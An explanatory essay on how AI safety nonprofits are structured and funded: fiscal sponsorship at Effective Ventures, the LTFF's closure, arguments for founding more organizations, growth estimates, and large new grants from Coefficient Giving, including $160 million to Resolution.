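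Leaving EV took a long time. Giving What We Can became independent on August 31, 2024, and 80,000 Hours (2025) announced its exit the following year, with two new British entities and a board for each. EA Funds and CEA had planned to merge as they left, but their exit was delayed, so they merged inside EV on July 1, 2025. By early 2026 the merged CEA was the last project there and hoped to leave by the middle of the year, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum*. Its operations team had grown from five people to 16 during 2025, out of a total staff of 66. That's a large operations team for one nonprofit, though it also processes grants and manages offices.

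### Risks that projects stop taking

Before EV announced its breakup, a forum writer who had once run a sponsored project argued that the larger harm of shared entities was in what they kept projects from doing. Because projects in one entity share legal and reputational risk, the writer reasoned, a risk can be worth taking for one project but not for the whole group, and the easiest way to protect the group is for everyone to do less and say less.

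Having to ask permission can deter people even when the answer would be yes. The writer described the leader of an EV project who wanted to comment publicly on a controversial issue. Someone at EV said no, and the leader gave up fairly quickly, although persistence might have worked. The writer then offered to let the leader tell the story in full under their own name, but that didn't happen because the leader would have had to check with busy colleagues first.

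It's hard to know how much weight to put on this, because nobody can count the statements that people didn't make, and the best-documented restrictions come from one badly prepared host in a crisis. EV's leaders later judged their communications policy too conservative, but they weren't sure a strict policy was a mistake, because it may have prevented lawsuits. The writer guessed that several large organizations shouldn't share an entity, but that sponsorship would still make sense for short projects and new groups. Most of the groups in the merger debate are small, and many are new, so even on this critic's view, sponsorship would make sense for many of them.

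The same effect occurred at the LTFF without a crisis. After the merger, its managers still chose which grants to recommend, but each grant had to pass CEA's checks, as EA Funds explained at the time. Most were well within what CEA could do. The legally awkward ones included grants to individuals, to companies, and for work close to policy and advocacy. Many of these took a disproportionate amount of time.

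In his statement on the fund's closure in 2026, the lead wrote that he had come to choose which grants to consider based on what CEA could handle. He called this a reasonable tradeoff for CEA, but not one he wanted to make himself. This problem is harder to notice than a host rejecting grants, because a grant that nobody proposes leaves no record.

This was only one reason the LTFF closed. The lead also wanted to do other work and thought grantmaking inside CEA suited people who could do it full-time. They saw the fund's track record as the product of particular people's judgment, so they didn't pass its name to a new team. TAIF, the successor fund, can still make these unusual grants, and CEA is trying to make them easier to process.

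The LTFF was part of a merged organization by then, so its experience isn't a reason to choose a merger over sponsorship. Two groups that merge also share all of their legal risk, but they have one leader who can decide how much risk to take, whereas a sponsor has to find a policy that a dozen leaders can accept.

Sponsors can reduce the danger, for example by putting sponsored projects in a subsidiary so that a disaster there is less likely to harm the parent. Wildeford said in 2023 that Rethink Priorities was considering this. But a subsidiary protects the parent only if the two are really separate. A commenter on Robinson's announcement doubted that this would have worked for EV, because making each project that independent would have defeated the purpose of centralizing. The same commenter preferred sponsors whose main job is sponsorship, with board members chosen for having the time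 and skill to oversee projects. Ashgro is closer to that model than Rethink Priorities or Convergence Analysis, whose own research would suffer if a sponsored project got into serious trouble.

A group that mostly wants help with its accounts can get it without joining a shared legal entity. Impact Ops, an agency that does SparkWell's bookkeeping, also sells finance, recruitment and setup help to nonprofits that still employ their own staff. The group then pays for its own board, insurance and tax filings, but its money isn't at risk from lawsuits against other groups.

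## Does the field need more organizations, and what do grantmakers say?

Mergers and umbrella organizations mostly rearrange people who already work in AI safety. Marius Hobbhahn was more worried about the people who couldn't get jobs in the field. In September 2023, a few months after starting Apollo Research, he argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that existing groups were turning away too many good applicants and couldn't grow fast enough to hire them.

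### Applicants with nowhere to go

Hobbhahn guessed that talented people outnumbered places by 2 to 20 times. The low figure counts people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of starting work, and the high figure includes anyone who could do so within six months with good mentoring. He had no solid method for this estimate and relied on Apollo's own hiring round, candidates he had seen training programs and AI companies reject, and what other employers told him.

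One commenter asked why salaries were so high if the pool of applicants was so large. Probably organizations compete for different people than the ones they reject. Few researchers can lead a project, but many would become useful after six months of guidance. A group can take them on only if it has someone to guide them, so a surplus of applicants doesn't by itself show that new groups could put them to work.

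Hobbhahn thought many fairly junior people had managed staff in other jobs or had good research instincts. He knew plenty without leadership experience whom he would trust with an agenda for three to ten researchers. He thought they could start without an original idea and spend a year repeating and extending other groups' work.

He also thought little would be lost even if more than half of the new groups folded, because many of their staff would otherwise have done no safety work, and some might have joined teams that make AI more capable. This argument is more convincing for junior staff than for founders, since anyone able to run a good research group could probably have had a senior job in an existing one.

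### How fast can existing organizations grow?

Hobbhahn supposed that making AI safe might be about as hard as the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people, or the Apollo program, which employed 400,000. He estimated that 100 to 500 people worked on the problem full-time, so the field would have to grow roughly a thousandfold. He expected transformative AI by 2033 or earlier and therefore wanted the field to grow tenfold every two years. He thought a handful of existing organizations could manage tenfold growth in about four years, but probably not in two.

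| Pace | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn's target for the field | 216% | 2 years |
| What he thought existing groups could manage | 78% | 4 years |
| Apollo Research, 2023–2026 | About 65% | 4–5 years |
| Technical AI safety staff, 2010–2025 | 21% | 12 years |

Tenfold growth in two years means multiplying by about 3.16 each year. A field of 100 to 500 people in September 2023 would have grown to between 1,000 and 5,000 by September 2025. McAleese counted about 600 technical staff. His 21% growth rate is weak evidence of what existing groups could do, because his method assumes that no organization ever grows.

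Apollo's history is better evidence on that point. It launched with eight people and has grown to around forty, according to Manifund (2026), a platform that gives individual "regrantors" a budget to hand out. So Hobbhahn's organization grew nearly as fast as he thought existing groups could. But Apollo is one of the field's successes, and most groups probably couldn't grow as fast.

Tripling every year would also be hard for a field made up entirely of new organizations. If headcount multiplies by 3.16 in a year and nobody leaves, 68% of the staff at the end have less than a year's experience. Splitting them among more organizations doesn't change that percentage, but more of the people with a little experience become directors, which helps only if they are good at the job.

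Another commenter thought that most people who could found an organization could also be managers in an existing one, and would probably achieve more there. Hobbhahn replied that existing groups were hiring so slowly that a founder could build a team faster than a new manager could, and that a founder might have a research agenda no current employer wanted. He agreed that joining an existing group was the better choice for most people, and for nearly everyone if a few organizations with 100 to 500 staff in total would be enough.

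The commenter then asked why small organizations should add people faster. If large and small organizations grow by the same percentage, as is usually assumed, merging small ones wouldn't speed up hiring. At 20% growth, a 50-person organization adds ten jobs, the same as ten five-person groups adding one each. But founding a new five-person group creates five jobs at once. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many jobs the founder would have created as a manager elsewhere, and in 2023 that number was probably small.

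### What funders said in 2023

Hobbhahn wanted funders to offer a quick "starter package", perhaps $250,000 to $500,000 for five people for six months. Two grantmakers commented on the post, but neither offered such a package.

Ajeya Cotra, who handled technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), said the funder wanted to spend more and might fund some new organizations. But it set a higher bar for paying someone to start an organization than for paying the same person to study or change careers. In its experience, seed grants often led to complications, particularly when the founders were young and inexperienced. Cotra was the only person there who worked mainly on technical research grants. She was very uncertain about how to treat new research groups, and senior staff hadn't had time to settle on a policy.

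An LTFF fund manager, speaking personally, expected that even if donations to the fund doubled, it would probably prioritize funding more independent researchers and its existing grantees over most new organizations. Hobbhahn considered independent research a poor substitute for a job because few people with families or established careers will take the risk, and many people work better in a team.

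So in 2023, funding a new five-person team was riskier than funding an individual and took more of a grantmaker's time than renewing an existing grant. Neither funder suggested that new teams should join existing groups instead.

### Are founders the bottleneck?

Ryan Kidd, who helps run the training program MATS, made a broader case for new organizations in November 2025. Applications to become a MATS fellow were growing 80% a year and applications to become a mentor 120%, but the number of working researchers was growing only 25%. At that rate the field would be six times larger in eight years. Kidd wanted it to be 10 to 100 times larger in that time, which would take growth of 33% to 78% a year.

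Kidd blamed the shortfall partly on status. Researchers usually got more prestige and better pay than people who built organizations, so ambitious people chose research. He also thought grantmakers had sometimes held back young organizations because they considered rapid growth risky. He acknowledged his own interest in the matter, having built an organization himself.

Several replies disputed the link between founders and growth. One critic pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and FAR AI could already take in large numbers of people, so anyone who only wanted a larger field could work there. The critic thought this would be bad in many cases, which is a reason to care about which organizations grow as well as how many people they employ. Jobs at AI companies don't replace independent groups if the aim is research that those companies neglect or would prefer not to publish.

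Another commenter said that founders constantly have to make hard judgments about research without a mentor or clear feedback. They struggled to name a successful AI safety organization without at least one highly experienced founder, and recommended spending some time in the field before founding one. Hobbhahn was more willing to let junior people try. The two views are compatible for a six-month trial by three people with a modest agenda, but much less so for an organization that intends to hire 20.

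A third objection was that new groups tend to copy successful ones. METR already tests AI models for dangerous abilities, so a fifth organization doing similar evaluations would add little, as would a fourth lab studying the inner workings of neural networks. The commenter wanted founders to look for neglected problems. This objection is also a reason to be careful with Hobbhahn's advice to begin by repeating other people's work, which may train a team well but gives it no obvious reason to stay separate afterward.

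People also disagreed about how good the extra applicants were. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and Kidd said that measures of technical ability had risen. A critic replied that a prestigious program attracts more people who are mainly good at getting in, and that half of recent participants couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human survival. One person who had attended both an early and a recent program thought average quality had fallen slightly but most participants in the later one were seriously concerned about the risk. Better programmers who care less about the problem would make useful employees in a well-run group but risky founders.

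### Coefficient Giving starts paying for growth

Money for expansion is now much easier to get. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Some of these commitments cover several years, so annual spending is growing more slowly than the commitments.

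Much of the money is going to expand existing groups. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, is getting more than $70 million over two years. In 2023, Hobbhahn described Redwood as a group that tried to grow quickly and then shrank. Epoch AI is getting $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient Giving gave it in the previous four years, and plans to roughly triple its capacity. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to ask for more, although it doesn't think every organization should grow.

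Other funders have also contributed, on a smaller scale. FAR AI received commitments of over $30 million in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

Coefficient Giving has also become much keener on new organizations than Cotra was in 2023. It approved an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after first speaking to the institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind to find more founders, especially among staff at AI companies. *Project Tailwind* describes talent scouts, a bounty for referring a successful founder, and pitch days. Coefficient Giving uses its own term, "philanthropic founders," for people who would build something useful that markets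 won't pay for.

Coefficient Giving says there are now more promising projects than people to work on them. This sounds like the opposite of what Hobbhahn saw, but both can be true because Hobbhahn's largest estimate counted people who needed months of mentoring, while Tailwind is looking for people who can start and lead an ambitious institution. More money may have made experienced leaders scarcer without creating enough jobs for beginners.

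The shortage of grantmakers also pushes money toward larger organizations. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, and that they will soon direct over $1 billion a year. If they gave out $1 billion in grants of $40,000, about the LTFF's average, each would have to make 400 to 800 grants a year. With grants of $1.8 million, Coefficient Giving's average in 2025, each would make 9 to 19. Even grantmakers who prefer very small groups would therefore find it hard to give them most of the money.

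### A merger with a $160 million grant

The largest of the new grants went to Resolution, a new nonprofit that had absorbed a smaller organization. Timaeus, the research group that Ashgro sponsored, announced in June 2026 that it was merging into Resolution, which is led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. Roughly half of the founding team came from Timaeus and half from the institute. AI safety nonprofits generally don't merge, and this exception is unusual because Resolution was new and half of its team came from a government body.

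Resolution is looking for theoretical reasons to believe that an AI system will behave well in situations where nobody can test it beforehand. Its founders want to do this in one large organization partly because they expect progress in one area to solve problems in another. For example, Timaeus's research on how neural networks learn might show when in training to intervene, and the institute's work on supervising AI systems might show what to change. They also argue that separate groups would have few chances to combine their ideas if they shared them only every six months and superintelligence arrived in a few years.

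Security is a newer argument for larger organizations. AI companies may refuse to give their most capable models to outside researchers who can't protect them, and good security is expensive whether it protects five researchers or fifty. The founders also want to automate much of their research, which takes engineers and a lot of computing power. Neither argument was central to Gooen's case in 2023, and both apply much more to technical research that needs the latest models than to a policy group.

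Resolution plans to preserve different approaches by having a handful of research directors, all reporting to Irving, with substantial control over their own agendas, hiring and team culture. It aims to have 40 to 80 full-time-equivalent staff within two years, which would make it one of the largest organizations in the field.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. The base grant alone is about three times what the LTFF gave out in its whole history. Coefficient Giving is the only initial funder, so the merged group has replaced several smaller donors with one very large one.

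Coefficient Giving funded a merged organization, but there is no public evidence that it proposed or brokered the merger. It could have influenced the decision, because grant talks must have begun by about the end of May, before Timaeus announced the merger. The first conversation about the grant took place six weeks before confirmation, and Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates the announcement to the week of July 10. No grantmaker appears to have publicly urged any two AI safety groups to merge.

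Resolution doesn't do much for the rejected applicants Hobbhahn was worried about. Its founders were already working on AI safety, and it doesn't currently plan to hire researchers who need substantial mentoring. It acknowledges that it may take experienced people who would otherwise have founded other groups, and that a large organization has an advantage in raising money. It plans to support smaller groups when it talks to funders, and the grant includes a small budget for funding work elsewhere.

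### Small grants that are supposed to lead somewhere

Timaeus also shows what a small grant can start. It began as a six-month project with $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors in August 2023, then received $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund that fall. Also in 2023, Hobbhahn named the work of Timaeus's leader, Jesse Hoogland, as something he'd fund with at least $500,000. Coefficient Giving gave Timaeus $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025, according to *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026). If Timaeus had needed to join a large organization to get funding, it might never have had a track record to bring to a merger.

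Manifund treats the original $143,000 like a stake in a startup and calculates that it would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million its regranting program had cost in total. This is a strange way to measure a charity's success, because although a later grant shows that another funder was impressed, the field still has to spend that money well. The calculation also depends on how much of Resolution's grant to credit to Timaeus.

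The Transformative AI Fund wants to make more of these first grants. When EA Funds launched it, it said that organizations are scarce and that money is useful only once there are groups that can hire people and run projects. It expects AI wealth to bring far more philanthropy and thinks many of the groups needed to use it don't exist yet. Grants above $300,000 should be rare, and a first $25,000 can determine whether a pilot happens. But the fund's seed money would cover only about 40 grants of $25,000, or six at its usual maximum of $150,000.

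New organizations can also get early help from sources other than Coefficient Giving. Manifund's 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, and Catalyze Impact took eleven new organizations through its incubator in the winter of 2024–25. These programs are far smaller than Coefficient Giving's grantmaking, but a new group may need help from only one of them.

Gooen accepted that funding many small groups could make sense if funders treated them somewhat like startups, by saying that growth was the aim and by no longer funding the groups that failed. Funders now largely say that they want growth. TAIF wants to create organizations that can absorb larger grants later, and Coefficient Giving is asking successful groups for bigger plans. A five-person group can now reasonably see its size as temporary, which was much harder when Cotra had no colleagues and grantmakers were wary of rapid growth.

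There's much less evidence on the second condition. EA Funds expects most of TAIF's grants to achieve little or nothing, but it hasn't said how it will decide whether a disappointing group gets a second grant. Coefficient Giving expects to reject many good proposals, which isn't the same as telling an existing grantee to close. Even the conditional part of Resolution's grant depends on hiring and computing needs, which reflect whether the organization can expand rather than whether its research works.

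TAIF plans to publish quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026. It would answer Gooen better if it included how many groups asked for a second grant, how many were refused, and what the staff of the refused groups did next. A high refusal rate wouldn't be a bad sign if those people soon found useful work elsewhere.

More money could make this discipline harder to keep. When donors are short of places to give, a weak group has more funders to try, and fewer of them will have time to look closely. The money could also disappear. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) how the field would cope if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. He suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn both have a lot invested in AI. After such a fall, a group that had tripled its staff with one donor's money would have to make much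 larger cuts than one that had stayed at five people.
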